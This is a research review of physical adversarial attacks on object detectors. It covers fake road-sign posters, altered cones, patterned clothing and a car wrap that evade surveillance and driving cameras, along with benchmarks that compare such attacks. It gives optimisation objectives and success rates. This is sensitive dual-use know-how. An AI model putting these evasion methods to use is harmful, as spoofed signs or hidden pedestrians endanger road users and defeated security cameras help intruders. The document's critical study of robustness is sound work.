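An appearing attack needs no access to a real sign, because the attacker can put a poster on a billboard, a parked van or a T-shirt. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, a method that uses an image generator to make posters that a detector identifies as a sign but people take for a logo or street art.

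The attacker writes a description of a sign for an image generator but replaces the part that people rely on to recognize it, for example by asking for a ghost where the word "STOP" should be. The program then adjusts the generator's starting noise and internal settings to raise the detector's score for the sign while keeping the picture close to the altered description.

These posters fool detectors partly because detectors and people use different features. When Ma and colleagues removed only the text from the description, the detector still reported a STOP sign in 82% of tests, but people recognised one in only 19% of the pictures. Removing the shape instead cut the detector's rate to 62%. Some of these posters are therefore close to real signs with the wording replaced, and the detector misreads them because it makes little use of the words.

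Detectors reported the intended sign in an average of 83.3% of frames in outdoor video taken from up to 30 metres away. The fake 5 km/h speed limit sign worked in 97–99% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. The fake STOP sign worked in 85% of frames in sun but only 48% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that a car's memory would make the attack succeed every time, even at night, but they did not test this on a car.

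Researchers tested two commercial cars from leading brands, which they do not name. One car cannot detect STOP signs, so they used a 5 km/h limit sign for it and a "Children Crossing" warning for the other. They drove past each poster ten times per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the poster either straight ahead or to one side. After each run they moved the car away to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs.

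The contrast with the 6.67% for hiding attacks fits the argument about memory but does not prove it, because the attacks and test procedures were different. The posters also fooled an ordinary detector in nearly every frame, so memory could have had little further effect. In the road tests, two cars on sale displayed signs that did not exist, but the tests did not establish how the cars would have behaved on a motorway or whether the posters would work on other brands.

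Ma and colleagues studied unnecessary stops only in a simulator. The simulated vehicle stopped for their STOP poster in all ten runs but never for the earlier posters, including the one by Zhao and colleagues. It detected that poster only at close range, too late to affect whether it stopped. So although a single detection may be enough to display a sign on the dashboard, it also has to come early to make a vehicle stop.

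The posters' disguise mostly worked, as 21% of 121 participants thought the pictures contained a real sign. But only 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, and a strange poster beside a road may attract attention.

### Crafted cones and 3D detectors

Automated driving systems must also locate objects. Many use a bird's-eye-view detector, which combines images from cameras around the car into an overhead map of the scene. Some add LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. A sticker that fools one camera might not fool a system with LiDAR, because the laser still records the object's shape.

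Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, tried to hide a traffic cone from three such detectors. They built a digital model of a cone and changed its colours. For the two detectors that use LiDAR, they also moved parts of its surface by up to 10 centimetres. They inserted the cone into nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and calculated what the front camera and LiDAR would have recorded as the car moved.

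An attack succeeded if it lowered the detector's confidence in the cone from 0.3 or more to below 0.3. New colours alone worked at every test position against DeepInteraction, which uses cameras and LiDAR, and at 85% of positions against BEVFormer, which uses only cameras. Against BEVFusion, which uses cameras and LiDAR, new colours worked at 23% of positions. Changing the shape as well raised this to 81%.

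BEVFormer carries information forward from earlier frames, which made the cone harder to hide. The attack succeeded for 86% of positions when the crafted cone was in every frame, but for 71% when it appeared only in the current frame, after an ordinary cone in the earlier ones. This memory is different from the cars' stored signs, but it also means that an attacker has to fool the system over time. The effect also depended on the viewpoint. A version crafted mainly for 6.5 metres cut BEVFormer's average confidence to 0.07 at that distance, but the confidence was 0.60 at 10 metres.

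These results are white-box, and each detector had its own cone. Cui and colleagues did not report whether a cone made for one detector fools another, and they left building a cone and testing it with real sensors to future work. They also did not connect the detectors to a driving system, so it is unknown whether a car would have hit the cone.

In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) compared older and recent detectors that use only LiDAR and found the recent ones just as vulnerable to attack. They argue that the field's benchmarks reward accuracy on ordinary scenes and should also measure resistance to attack.

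## Person and vehicle detection in surveillance cameras

Many surveillance cameras now feed video to a detector that picks out people and vehicles. The operator can set an alarm for intruders or search weeks of footage for a red van. Someone the detector misses still appears in the recording, but no alarm goes off and a later search does not find them. Most attacks on these cameras are therefore hiding attacks. As with stickers on road signs, the difficulty is that the camera has many chances to detect the target.

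### A cardboard patch from 2019

The first physical attacks on detectors targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in build, clothing and pose. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, tried to hide them with a cardboard square about 40 centimetres wide, held in front of the body. The team, from KU Leuven in Belgium, ran the detector YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians and pasted the patch onto everyone it found, with random changes in size, angle and lighting. They then adjusted the patch to make the following sum as small as possible:

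minimise L_obj + α · L_nps + β · L_tv

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image, so reducing it makes the detector less confident that anyone is there. L_nps keeps the patch printable by adding up how far each pixel's colour is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. L_tv keeps the patch smooth by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The weights α and β set how much printability and smoothness count.

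On test photographs, YOLOv2 found 26% of the people with a patch designed to lower its objectness score, and 87% of those with a patch of random noise, which tested the effect of merely covering part of the body. The score without any patch was 100% by construction, because Thys and colleagues used the detector's own output as the correct answer. Patches designed to lower the "person" score instead worked much less well, and YOLOv2 still found 78% of people. When the team lowered both scores together, one patch resembled a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

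All these figures come from patches pasted into photographs. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch and reported that it worked quite well if held in the right position, but they gave no success rate. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. Thys and colleagues predicted that simulating clothing would lead to a T-shirt that hides its wearer from cameras that use YOLO, and researchers have pursued that idea since.

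### Clothing for cameras above the street

Researchers designed most early patches for a camera at eye level, but street cameras look down on people from a pole or a wall. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) made patterned clothing for that view. Their program optimises one pattern in three settings at once: pasted onto people in photographs, on single views of clothed 3D figures in random poses, and on short sequences of a figure in motion.

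The program uses sequences of frames because a pattern optimised one image at a time may flicker, hiding the wearer in one frame and failing in the next, when the cloth has moved. It penalises every frame in which the detector finds the person, and the penalty grows with the number of consecutive misses just before that frame. It also joins repeated copies of the pattern along lines where small changes affect the detector least, because visible seams can weaken the attack and reveal it.

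For the physical tests, people wore the printed clothing in front of a Hikvision surveillance camera mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. Huang and colleagues analysed the images with public research detectors, not a camera maker's own software. YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 392 of 525 images (75%), and its average confidence fell from 84% to 39%. The team had crafted the pattern on YOLOv5 itself, so this is a white-box result.

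How people moved made a large difference to detection. YOLOv5 always found people in ordinary clothes. It found people in the patterned clothing 9% of the time when they stood still, 8% when they sneaked, 16% when they ran, 29% when they swung their arms and 36% when they walked. Moving limbs cover parts of the pattern and reveal the shape of the body. Most people under a street camera are walking, and at the camera's 25 frames a second, a 36% rate means about nine detections every second, which would be more than enough to trigger an alarm that requires only one.

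Gaps in detection do more damage to a system that has to follow someone. Such systems use a tracker, a program that links detections across frames into a path. In a simulated street junction, the clothing raised the failure rate of the tracker ByteTrack from 8% to 89% and that of DeepSORT from 8% to 57%. DeepSORT's longest loss of the target grew from 10 frames to 74, about three seconds at 25 frames a second. The failure rate of QDTrack, which compares a person's appearance over time, rose only from 15% to 29%. SiamRPN++ was almost unaffected because it follows a stored picture of the target instead of using a detector. The effect of the same shirt could therefore vary greatly between camera systems, even with identical video.

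### When the camera uses a different detector

Someone who buys a patterned shirt does not know which detector a camera runs. Huang and colleagues tested how well patterns developed on one detector worked against others. Deformable DETR is a later version of DETR, and the last three rows of the table use the smallest version of each YOLO model.

| Pattern crafted on | Tested on | Wearers missed |
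|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
| YOLOv2, v3 or v5 | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |
| YOLOv2, v3 or v5 | Deformable DETR | 16–62% |
| Deformable DETR | YOLO versions | 74–75% |
| YOLOv2 | YOLOv8 | 36% |
| YOLOv2 | YOLOv10 | 33% |
| YOLOv2 | YOLOv12 | 8% |

A pattern made on one YOLO version can often fool another, but it is far less likely to fool the two-stage Faster R-CNN. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Faster R-CNN missed about 6% of people even with a plain white pattern, so the weakest transferred pattern had no measurable effect. Another of their tables contradicts the lower figures, giving 79% for a pattern that was supposedly also made on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, and they do not explain the difference. The lower figures agree with their discussion and with what Thys and colleagues found in 2019.

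The 87% is also less useful to an attacker than it looks, because it comes from testing a newer model's pattern on a detector from 2017. A garment someone already owns would have to work against newer detectors, and the effect of older models' patterns on newer models had almost disappeared by YOLOv12 (2025).

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) present the year's other notable design, a printed square called TriPatch, in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. They argue that a detector can recover from an attack on only one of its steps. For example, if the confidence falls but the box is still accurate, the final filtering may keep the detection. TriPatch therefore simultaneously lowers the confidence, pushes the boxes away from the person and disrupts non-maximum suppression. A fourth term limits the patch's colours and keeps it smooth.

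Yan and colleagues pasted their patches into pedestrian photographs and tested eight detectors, again counting each detector's output on the clean photographs as 100%. Patches crafted on the detector being tested cut mean average precision to 0.9 for YOLOv2, 7 for YOLOv9 and 28 for Faster R-CNN. The text and table headings are inconsistent about which model is the target in the transfer tests, but every combination on these photographs scored 45 or lower. That suggests much better transfer than *AdvSerial* found. But mean average precision does not measure the share of people missed, and these patches were not printed or photographed.

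The two papers also suggest that a method for making adversarial patterns can still work against newer detectors when older patterns made with it fail. Huang and colleagues used the original 2019 patch, and YOLOv12 still found 95% of the people with it. A T-shirt pattern from 2020 did no better. Yan and colleagues used the 2019 method, presumably crafting a new patch for each detector, and it cut YOLOv9's score to 16. A camera's owner can quickly install a new detector, and the wearer then has to print new clothes to evade it.

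### Distance, angle and folds

Yan and colleagues also tested a printed TriPatch on people, with 20 trials at each combination of three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres) and three angles (up to 30 degrees to either side). They report high success rates, but only at these short distances. They call 1.5 metres far range for surveillance, which is hard to accept. On the Hikvision camera in the *AdvSerial* tests, their 24-centimetre patch would span about 160 pixels at 1.5 metres and only 16 at 15 metres.

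Tests at longer range give conflicting results on the effect of distance. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) tested clothing made to fool YOLOv9 on a thermal camera, at 1 to 12 metres and from all sides. The attack weakened quickly beyond 8 metres because the pattern became too small. In the *AdvSerial* tests, at 5 to 30 metres, the detectors' confidence in the wearer fell as the distance grew. Distance also leaves the detector with less visual detail of the person, so the outcome depends on whether the pattern or the person's shape becomes unrecognisable first.

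The thermal study is also a good example of how to run a control. Its clothing hid the wearer in 80% of indoor images and 77% of outdoor ones, compared with 27% and 23% for clothes with a random pattern, and 7% and 8% for ordinary clothes. Any odd pattern would therefore have produced about a third of the apparent success. The simulated weather tests in *AdvSerial* need the same correction. One pattern hid people in 79% of images on a clear night, but the detector also missed 31% of people without any pattern at night, compared with 6% in sunshine.

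Viewing angle was the main weakness of flat patches, and newer clothing has largely overcome it, at least on the detectors it was made for. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) notes that some earlier methods worked only within 30 degrees of the front and at 3 to 6 metres. Its own clothing, based on a 3D model of the body, worked from every side and at 2.5 to 20 metres. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that its camouflage clothing hid the wearer more than 90% of the time at most angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The patterns in *AdvSerial* were less consistent across angles, and those for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 failed almost completely from a few directions behind the wearer.

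An older experiment shows why simulation alone is a poor guide. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) put printed patches in a fixed indoor scene with a cup, a tennis racket and other objects, then repeated each test digitally. Nobody wore the patches, so cloth did not affect the results. Their main patch was meant to stop YOLOv3 from detecting anything in the scene. It still worked when tilted by up to 40 degrees, but lost its effect when rotated by more than 20 degrees in its own plane, like a picture hanging crooked. This happened in both the digital and physical tests, although the digital patch was stronger.

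When the scene became so bright that parts of the image turned pure white, the printed patch stopped working, while the digital patch was unaffected at every brightness. Under a coloured lamp, the detector's mean average precision was 0.40 with the printed patch but 0.14 in the closest digital imitation that Schack and colleagues could produce, so the simulation made the patch look far more effective than it was.

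Cloth also folds and casts shadows, which adds to these problems. A researcher at the US technology company Two Six Technologies describes two attempts to hide a person from a detector, one with duct tape and one with cardboard squares. Both worked in simulation but failed when worn. The squares did not stay in place or face the camera, and the simulation had not captured how materials wrap, bend and cast shadows.

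Even the better physical tests are small. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested its clothes on two people of similar age, both at least 178 centimetres tall, who turned in circles before a camera. It averaged the results over individual frames, which can hide whether the detector ever found the wearer, and a single detection may be enough to raise an alarm. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) adds a stricter measure, the share of videos in which the detector never finds the wearer. An attack that hides the wearer in 95% of the frames of every video could score 0% on this measure.

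### The wrapped car and the Hawaiian shirt

In August 2026, a test on a Toyota brought these ideas to a wide public. Bill Swearingen, a security professional, runs noRecognition, a project that generates patterns to defeat surveillance software. He presented it at DEF CON, a hacker conference. He and the car channel Donut Media had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and driven it past a camera from Flock Safety, whose number-plate cameras are common on US roads. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective." According to Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026), the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing.

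Donut Media's video, released later, shows a more modest result. According to Carscoops (2026), the camera identified the unwrapped car as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car when the pattern covered the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. Swearingen says the camera does not save a picture if its confidence is below 75%, but Flock has not confirmed that figure.

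The video shows that one live Flock camera failed to trigger on one car that nobody could safely drive in traffic. None of the reports gives the number of passes or the range of speeds and distances, and none mentions a test with plain vinyl over the same bodywork and windows. Without that test, nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from covering the car's recognizable features.

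Swearingen's wider claims rest on about 31 million digital tests. TechSpot reports that his patterns can defeat all 11 open-source algorithms he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. These results don't establish that the patterns fool the products themselves, because a product may use a retrained version of a public model, and its other software also affects what it records. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* nevertheless concludes that they do, while noting that he has released few technical details.

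In *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026), Swearingen says he can beat any single model he has tested but is still looking for one pattern that transfers across many at once. Beating 11 models therefore does not mean that one pattern beats them all. He sells a T-shirt, a sweatshirt and a neck gaiter with these patterns, and keeps the strongest ones offline so that camera operators cannot train their software on them, which also prevents outsiders from testing them.

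The only available success rates are second-hand, from an amateur-radio blog, hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026). It reports that full-coverage clothing hid people from a person detector taken from a commercial camera's software in 148 of 240 simulated tests (62%). It also says the project subtracts the result for plain black clothing of the same size, which is the right control. If correct, the figures are respectable for a simulation, but they do not show how well printed clothes work when people wear them.

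Flock does not appear to have responded publicly to the wrap. A statement it made in September was about a separate incident, in which hackers took down a camera and copied it. The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026), relaying an investigation by Wired and 404 Media, says the camera takes roughly 28 to 100 photographs when something moves into view, and its software detects people as well as vehicles. As with road signs, a pattern that works most of the time may not be enough. If a pattern had an independent 90% chance of evading detection in each photograph, it would evade detection in all 28 about 5% of the time. The real chance would be higher because the photographs are so similar.

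There is even less evidence for Digital Camouflage, a colourful Hawaiian shirt by the Berlin digital artist Simon Weckert. He had an AI system try patterns until one deceived a detector, and tested the result on an open-source YOLO model. In PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human*, he says that the saturated colours trigger strong responses in the network and the overlapping shapes break up the body's outline. This is plausible, but it is his own interpretation, and the article reports no success rate and no test on a surveillance product.

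A reviewer for the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* tested garments from two other brands against an off-the-shelf security camera and walked past it undetected in all of them. Reflective glasses did not prevent an alert. The test was informal and used only one camera, and the review does not report how the camera responded to ordinary clothes at the same spot. However, it tested a finished product, which most of the academic studies did not.

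### Privacy and evasion

Swearingen describes his patterns as a way to opt out of tracking, and says he began after feeling uneasy about cameras at a protest. The scale of the tracking partly supports his argument. The US has over 100,000 plate readers, most of them Flock's, according to Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*. Police can search the footage by description, and 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found at least hundreds of searches for people, some mentioning race or signs of political affiliation. In August 2026, police arrested a Florida officer who had made more than 700 unauthorised searches for his estranged wife's car, according to Fortune (2026).

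The same cameras also help solve serious crimes. Fortune describes how police used Flock to identify a shooting suspect's rental car and traced him to a storage unit in New Hampshire in less than a week. In 2019, Thys and colleagues warned that intruders could use a patch to get past a security camera. A pattern that works for the officer's wife works equally well for a gunman, and the seller of the shirt can't tell which kind of buyer they are dealing with.

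How much either of them would gain is less clear. The wrap leaves the number plate uncovered, since hiding it is illegal, and Cluley leaves open whether lawmakers might ban the patterns too. An investigator who knows roughly when to look can still watch the recording. Carscoops points out that a car covered in a dazzling print would be easy to spot. A person in matching clothes would be too. The patterns offer more protection against automatic searches of everyone who passes than against a person looking for one suspect.

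Clothing designed to fool detectors may also put the wearer in danger. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to avoid hitting people, and Yan and colleagues warn that a patch could make a self-driving car miss a pedestrian. If an approaching car uses the same detector as the street cameras a shirt was designed to fool, the car might not detect the wearer, whose safety would then depend on the driver paying attention.

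## Benchmarks that compare attacks across many detectors

The tests of *AdvSerial* and TriPatch gave very different results for how well a pattern made for one person detector works on another. It is hard to tell which is closer to the truth because the two teams used different photographs, detectors and scores. Most published attacks on detectors are hard to compare for the same reason. A benchmark addresses this by testing many attacks, many detectors or both under the same conditions.

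### Why published figures don't line up

Some teams test on an entire public photo dataset, while others use part of one or their own video. Nguyen and colleagues point out that teams also differ in whether they attack every class of object or only one, and in how many queries they allow. Many teams never released their code, and the available code often needs incompatible versions of other software, so an outsider can't simply rerun everything on one machine. Teams also use conflicting definitions of ε and of success.

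Detectors with the same name can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to an attack. Winter and colleagues tested TOG, an attack from 2020, on two implementations of YOLOv3. It cut mean average precision (mAP) from 78.7 to 1.9 on the implementation that came with the attack, but only from 75.8 to 59.5 on one from a standard software library.

The way a benchmark scores detections can affect the result as much as the attack does. *Benchmarking and deeper analysis of adversarial patch attack on object detectors* (Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2022) tested whether YOLOv2 could still find people elsewhere in a picture with a patch in one corner. One patch cut average precision for people from 76 to 11, but the score was 74 when false boxes on the patch itself were excluded. A different patch did hide distant people, and lowered the score to 59 whether or not boxes on the patch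 were counted. The score returned to 76 when YOLOv2 used different parameters, and moving the patch to the opposite corner also removed most of the effect.

Three benchmarks try to make attack results comparable. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) draws patches onto photographs of real road signs. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a driving simulator. Winter and colleagues compared faint perturbations of the whole image.

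| | REAP | PADetBench | Winter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 8,433 street photographs | 7,200 simulated views per attack | public photographs of everyday objects |
| Attacks | patches made for each type of sign | 23 published patterns and patches | 4 kinds of perturbation |
| Detectors | 3 | 48 | 7 |
| Main measure | signs missed or mislabelled | recall | mAP, with separate scores for place and label |

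### REAP: patches on photographs of real signs

Attaching printed patches to thousands of signs would be very expensive, and pasting flat squares into photographs ignores the angle and the light. Hingun and colleagues instead simulated how a patch would look on each of 14,651 signs in Mapillary Vistas, a public collection of street photographs from around the world.

The collection includes an outline of each sign. A program fits a polygon or an ellipse to the outline and picks four reference points on it. It compares these with the same points on a sign seen from straight ahead to calculate the perspective, then distorts the patch to match. A triangular sign has only three corners, so the program can match its tilt and stretch but not its full perspective. The researchers checked the results by eye and corrected mistakes.

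The program then adjusts the patch to the light with a simple formula:

rendered patch = α · P + β

P stands for the patch's pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The offset β is the 20th percentile of the sign's own pixel values, and α is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. For a sign in the shade, the 20th and 80th percentiles might be 0.1 and 0.4, which makes α 0.3. A white pixel in the patch then becomes 0.4 and a black one 0.1, so the patch loses most of its contrast.

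This study compared its simulated patches with real ones, although Nguyen and colleagues write that it did not. The researchers photographed 11 signs in four settings, with and without a real patch, and rendered the patch onto the photographs of the bare signs. Using full perspective placed the patch's corners about a third more accurately than only moving and resizing it, and the typical colour error was 0.11. A detector may still respond differently to the real and simulated versions, even when their corners and colours closely match.

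In the main test, the attacker has the detector's files and makes one patch for each of 100 types of sign, using five photographs per type. The patch is then tested on all the other signs of that type. This suits an attacker who wants to hand out identical stickers. The table gives the percentage of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled. YOLOF is a one-stage convolutional detector, and DINO is a later relative of the transformer detector DETR.

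| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 19% | 14% |
| 10 by 10 inches | 15% | 34% | 32% |
| 10 by 20 inches | 22% | 43% | 35% |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | 50% | 73% | 63% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be less of a threat than people had believed. This conclusion holds for the small patch, which added 11 to 18 percentage points. It is harder to accept for the largest patch, which defeated the detectors on at least half of the signs and is close in size to the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used on stop signs.

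The evidence against simpler simulations is stronger. The researchers repeated the test using the method of many earlier papers, pasting one drawn sign of each type at random onto background photographs. For this test, they grouped the signs into 11 shapes and sizes. The small patch succeeded on 57–89% of the drawn signs, depending on the detector, but on only 28–39% of the photographed ones. The sign types that were easiest to attack as drawings were often not the easiest in photographs, so subtracting a fixed amount from the older figures would not correct them.

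Lighting accounted for much of the difference. Leaving out the lighting step but keeping the perspective raised the attack's success rate by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the perspective had a smaller effect.

REAP's figures describe single photographs, so a 50% miss rate is far from a 50% success rate against a car that keeps track of signs it has already detected. The rendering also omits printing errors and any processing by the car's own camera, and the attacker is assumed to know the detector completely, which few real attackers would. These simplifications probably make the attacks look stronger than they would be on the road. The assumed sign size could shift the results either way, because stop signs come in several sizes and the photographs don't show which one is in view.

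### PADetBench: the same scene for every attack

Attack patterns filmed by different teams are hard to compare because shadows and camera angles vary, and both affect detectors. In a simulator, researchers can repaint a car and keep the rest of the scene the same. Lian and colleagues used CARLA, a simulator built for self-driving car research, to apply patterns from published attacks to virtual cars and people and photograph each from the same set of viewpoints.

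The benchmark has 7,200 images for each attack, covering every combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three locations. Lian and colleagues also made matching sets with no pattern and with random noise, the control that many tests of patterned clothing lack. The main results cover 20 attacks on vehicles and people, while road-sign attacks appear only in a small extra test.

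The main measure is recall, which Lian and colleagues prefer to mAP because these attacks mostly aim to hide something, and the share of objects missed is simply one minus the recall. They then calculate an attack success rate:

success rate = 1 − (recall with the pattern ÷ recall without it)

REAP defines success rate differently, as the share of objects the detector found at first that it then loses under attack. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 plain cars. With a pattern on every car, it loses 20 of those 90 but finds 10 that it had missed before, for a total of 80. The success rate is 11% by the formula above and 22% by REAP's definition.

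Patterns on vehicles worked much better than patterns on people. They cut the average recall of some detectors by as much as half, while the average loss for people was below 20% for every detector. The best vehicle pattern, ACTIVE, had success rates above 70% on some detectors, while some other vehicle patterns never passed 20%. Lian and colleagues suggest that vehicle patterns work better because designers usually optimise them on a 3D model of the car, whereas most patterns for people are flat patches that work from only a few directions. The most effective pattern against person detection, AdvTexture, is designed to allow for the shape of the body.

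Some of the weak results are poor evidence of how well the attacks work. The benchmark includes patterns designed for other tasks, such as fooling systems that estimate distance or look for vehicles from the air, so it is unsurprising that they did poorly against ordinary detectors.

Recent YOLO versions and several other new detectors resisted most of the patterns. A detector's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its resistance. Many attacks did worse than in their original papers, which Lian and colleagues attribute to newer detectors and a wider range of conditions.

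However, nobody redesigned the patterns for the 48 detectors, so the benchmark provides little evidence about an attacker who designs a new pattern using a copy of the detector. Simulated streets also lack the variety of real ones, which is why Hingun and colleagues rejected simulators. PADetBench scores each still image separately, so it can't show whether an attack would make a tracker lose a car or prevent an alarm from sounding.

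### Errors of place and errors of label

Winter and colleagues left out patches and printed objects altogether, because nobody can reproduce the lighting and camera angle of a physical test exactly. They took detectors trained on COCO, ran them on the test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, and counted a box as correctly placed above an IoU of 0.5. They chose recent attacks with public code:

- CAA and EBAD make detectors give objects the wrong label.
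- OSFD distorts the features that a network extracts from an object, and causes errors of every kind.
- Phantom Sponges adds objects that do not exist.

The benchmark does not test hiding objects from detectors, the attack goal that matters most for surveillance cameras and road signs, because its developers found no recent full-image hiding attack with public code.

Winter and colleagues added two measures to distinguish objects the detector missed from objects it mislabelled, since either can lower mAP. AP_loc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a dog labelled "cat" still counts as found. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the number of objects with both a correct box and a correct label, divided by the number of real objects.

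Suppose a detector correctly detects all ten objects in a photograph. If an attack changes five labels but leaves the boxes alone, AP_loc stays at 100% and CSR falls to 50%. If it hides five objects instead, both fall to 50%. A missed object lowers CSR too, although Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localization errors. Distinguishing mislabeled objects from missed ones therefore requires comparing both numbers.

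That comparison works well for EBAD. When they crafted it on YOLOv3 and tested it on the same detector, AP_loc fell by 20% and CSR by 51%, as one would expect from an attack on labels. OSFD reversed the pattern, with falls of 94% and 70%. False boxes probably explain this, since they lower AP_loc and do not enter into CSR. (The figures on place and label for two of the detectors, FCOS and Mask R-CNN, are identical to the last decimal, which is probably a copying error. Their mAP figures differ.)

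### How visible a change is

A fair comparison also has to consider how visible each attack's changes are. Attacks are usually limited by the largest change to any pixel value, regardless of how many pixels change. A picture with one pixel altered by 7 points therefore gets the same score as one with every pixel altered by 7 points.

Winter and colleagues ran most attacks at their published settings and measured the resulting images with LPIPS, the neural-network score that Hao and colleagues had used for altered news photographs. OSFD changed no pixel value by more than 7 points, which made it the subtlest attack in the benchmark by the usual measure, the largest change allowed to any pixel value. But its images had an average LPIPS score of 0.19, against 0.11 for EBAD with a limit of 10, and they looked visibly worse. Another standard measure, the square root of the summed squared changes,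 agreed better with LPIPS because it counts every pixel.

The researchers' impression was that changes are hardly noticeable below an average LPIPS of 0.2 and obvious above 0.3. They did not test this on viewers, and Hao and colleagues had set the threshold for similar pictures at about 0.1. Scores also varied widely between photographs. One setting of CAA averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so an attack that is invisible in one photograph may visibly damage another.

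On one graphics card, EBAD took 17 seconds to compute the perturbation for each image, OSFD took 44 and CAA took 84. At OSFD's speed, an attacker would need about 18 minutes to prepare one second of video at 25 frames a second. The benchmark contains no video and adds perturbations directly to image files, without passing them through a camera.

### Do transformer detectors resist attacks made on older ones?

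Winter and colleagues' most far-reaching conclusion from this benchmark is that current attacks transfer poorly from convolutional networks to detectors based on transformers. Convolutional networks analyse an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The table gives the percentage by which an attack cut each detector's mAP. The backbone is the part of the network that turns pixels into features for the rest to use. ResNet, DarkNet and CSPNet are convolutional, and Swin is a transformer.

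| Detector and backbone | EBAD made on YOLOv3 | OSFD made on YOLOv3 | OSFD made on Faster R-CNN | OSFD made on Mask R-CNN (Swin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, DarkNet | 75% | 91% | 70% | 67% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet | 73% | 91% | 96% | 90% |
| YOLOX, CSPNet | 12% | 84% | 70% | 76% |
| DETR, ResNet | 54% | 90% | 93% | 90% |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin | 17% | 86% | 78% | 99% |
| DINO, large Swin | 5% | 27% | 15% | 40% |

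DINO resisted the attacks unusually well, but the table does not show that transformers do so in general. DETR is a transformer detector, and OSFD cut its mAP by about 90% whichever surrogate was used. Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone here, lost 86% of its mAP on images made using YOLOv3. YOLOX is convolutional and resisted EBAD almost as well as DINO did. The evidence for a general transformer advantage comes from DINO alone, which also has a very large backbone.

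EBAD's 5% also understates how effective the attack is. EBAD normally refines its images by querying the target and reading its errors, but in the benchmark it could query only the surrogate models, so it got no feedback from DINO.

Attacking DINO directly tests whether the model itself is robust. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) reports such an attack, made with full knowledge of the model. The attack disrupts the attention calculation in the layers that prepare the image for detection. It changed pixel values by at most 8 points and cut the mAP of DINO with the large Swin backbone from 56.8 to 1.4, while random noise of the same strength left it at 56.2. In the same comparison, attacks made on surrogate models left it at 42–51, even though most of them were allowed changes twice as large.

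DINO therefore has the weakness, and the older attacks fail to reach it. REAP points the same way for patches, since the small patch raised DINO's miss rate by 18 percentage points and Faster R-CNN's by only 11. (With signs grouped by shape, DINO was the harder of the two to fool.)

How well an attack transfers seems to depend heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. In Winter and colleagues' test, DINO lost 15% and 27% to OSFD images made on convolutional surrogates, but 40% when the surrogate had a Swin backbone like DINO's. Jayasundara and colleagues tested a smaller DINO with the same type of ResNet backbone as DETR. Images made on DETR cut this DINO's mAP from 49.2 to 12.2, and images made on this DINO cut DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 12.4.

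A direct attack can be fragile. AFOG, an earlier attack designed for transformer detectors, resizes the picture before perturbing it. When Winter and colleagues tested it, DETR scored 13 on the perturbed image at the new size and 67 after they returned the image to its original dimensions. Any product that resizes its input might undo such an attack by accident.

Liang and Pun (2026), in *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, found that existing attacks of this type moved an image's pixels without moving the bounding boxes to match. Attackers often calculate a perturbation over many randomly altered copies of the picture, for example with blocks shuffled or the whole image rotated, to keep it from depending too closely on the surrogate. This works well against classifiers because rotating a picture of a cat doesn't change its label, but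 a detector's correct answer also includes the cat's position, which changes with the rotation.

If the program swaps the left and right halves of a picture 640 pixels wide, a sign that spanned pixels 20 to 60 moves to pixels 340 to 380. If its box still spans 20 to 60, the attack tries to disturb a detection where there is no sign. Liang and Pun avoid this by moving the boxes together with the pixels.

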